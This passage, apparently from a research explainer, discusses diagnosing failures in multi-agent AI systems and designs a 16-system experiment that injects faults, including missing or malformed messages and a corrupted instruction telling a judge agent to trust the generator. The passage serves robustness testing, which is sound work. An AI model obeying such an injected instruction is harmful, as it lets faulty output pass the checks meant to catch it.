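Knowing a system's structure can make diagnosis easier. Liu and colleagues found that the types of failure differed between topologies in 851 existing logs. When they gave a small model the topology and its typical failures along with the log, its score for naming the failure types rose from 0.173 to 0.350, where 1 is perfect. Each topology in the existing logs was tied to a particular framework and its tasks, so the association could not show that structure causes the difference. The researchers report similar patterns in 408 runs of four topologies built in one framework, which is better evidence that it does. Their method classifies failures but does not estimate how many a topology prevents.

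### A minimal experiment

An experiment on all four sources of tolerance could give each source two settings:

- Architecture: with or without a critique loop
- Rules: with or without a message handler that resends, removes duplicates and checks fields
- Prompts: protective wording, or neutral text of the same length
- Reasoning: a weaker or a stronger model

This makes 16 systems. Each would run on the same tasks under five conditions: no fault, a missing message, a malformed message, well-formed but wrong content, and a corrupted instruction. With 100 tasks and three repetitions, the total is 24,000 runs, somewhat fewer than Zhou and colleagues carried out. Testing only two of the sources would take 6,000. A designer could also run a carefully chosen half of the 16 systems. That would still measure the average effect of each source if interactions among three sources are negligible, but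 it couldn't separate the interaction between one pair of sources from the interaction between another.

The number of runs determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. With 300 independent runs per system and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 8 points for the difference between two systems and 11 points for an interaction, which is a difference between two such differences. The experiment could detect the 20-point interaction in the invented example, but not one of 5 points. Repeated runs of one task tend to give similar results, which widens these margins, while comparing systems on the same tasks narrows them.

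The fault has to be the same in all 16 systems. An instruction telling the judge to trust the generator can't be used in a system without a judge, so the corrupted instruction should go to an agent that every system has. Experimenters should inject a message fault at a fixed point in the work and record whether it took effect.

Compute should also be controlled, because a critic adds model calls and might help only through the extra computation. The version without a critic should have the same total token limit and be able to use the tokens the critic would have used, for example on a longer first attempt. Reports should give the limit and the tokens and calls each system actually used. A stronger model usually costs more per token, so comparing it with a weaker model at equal tokens can give a different result from comparing them at equal cost.

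Publishing the success rates of all 16 systems under each condition would let other designers recalculate each source's credit based on the faults they expect. A company whose agents rarely lose messages but often work from outdated documents can give more weight to the runs with wrong content.
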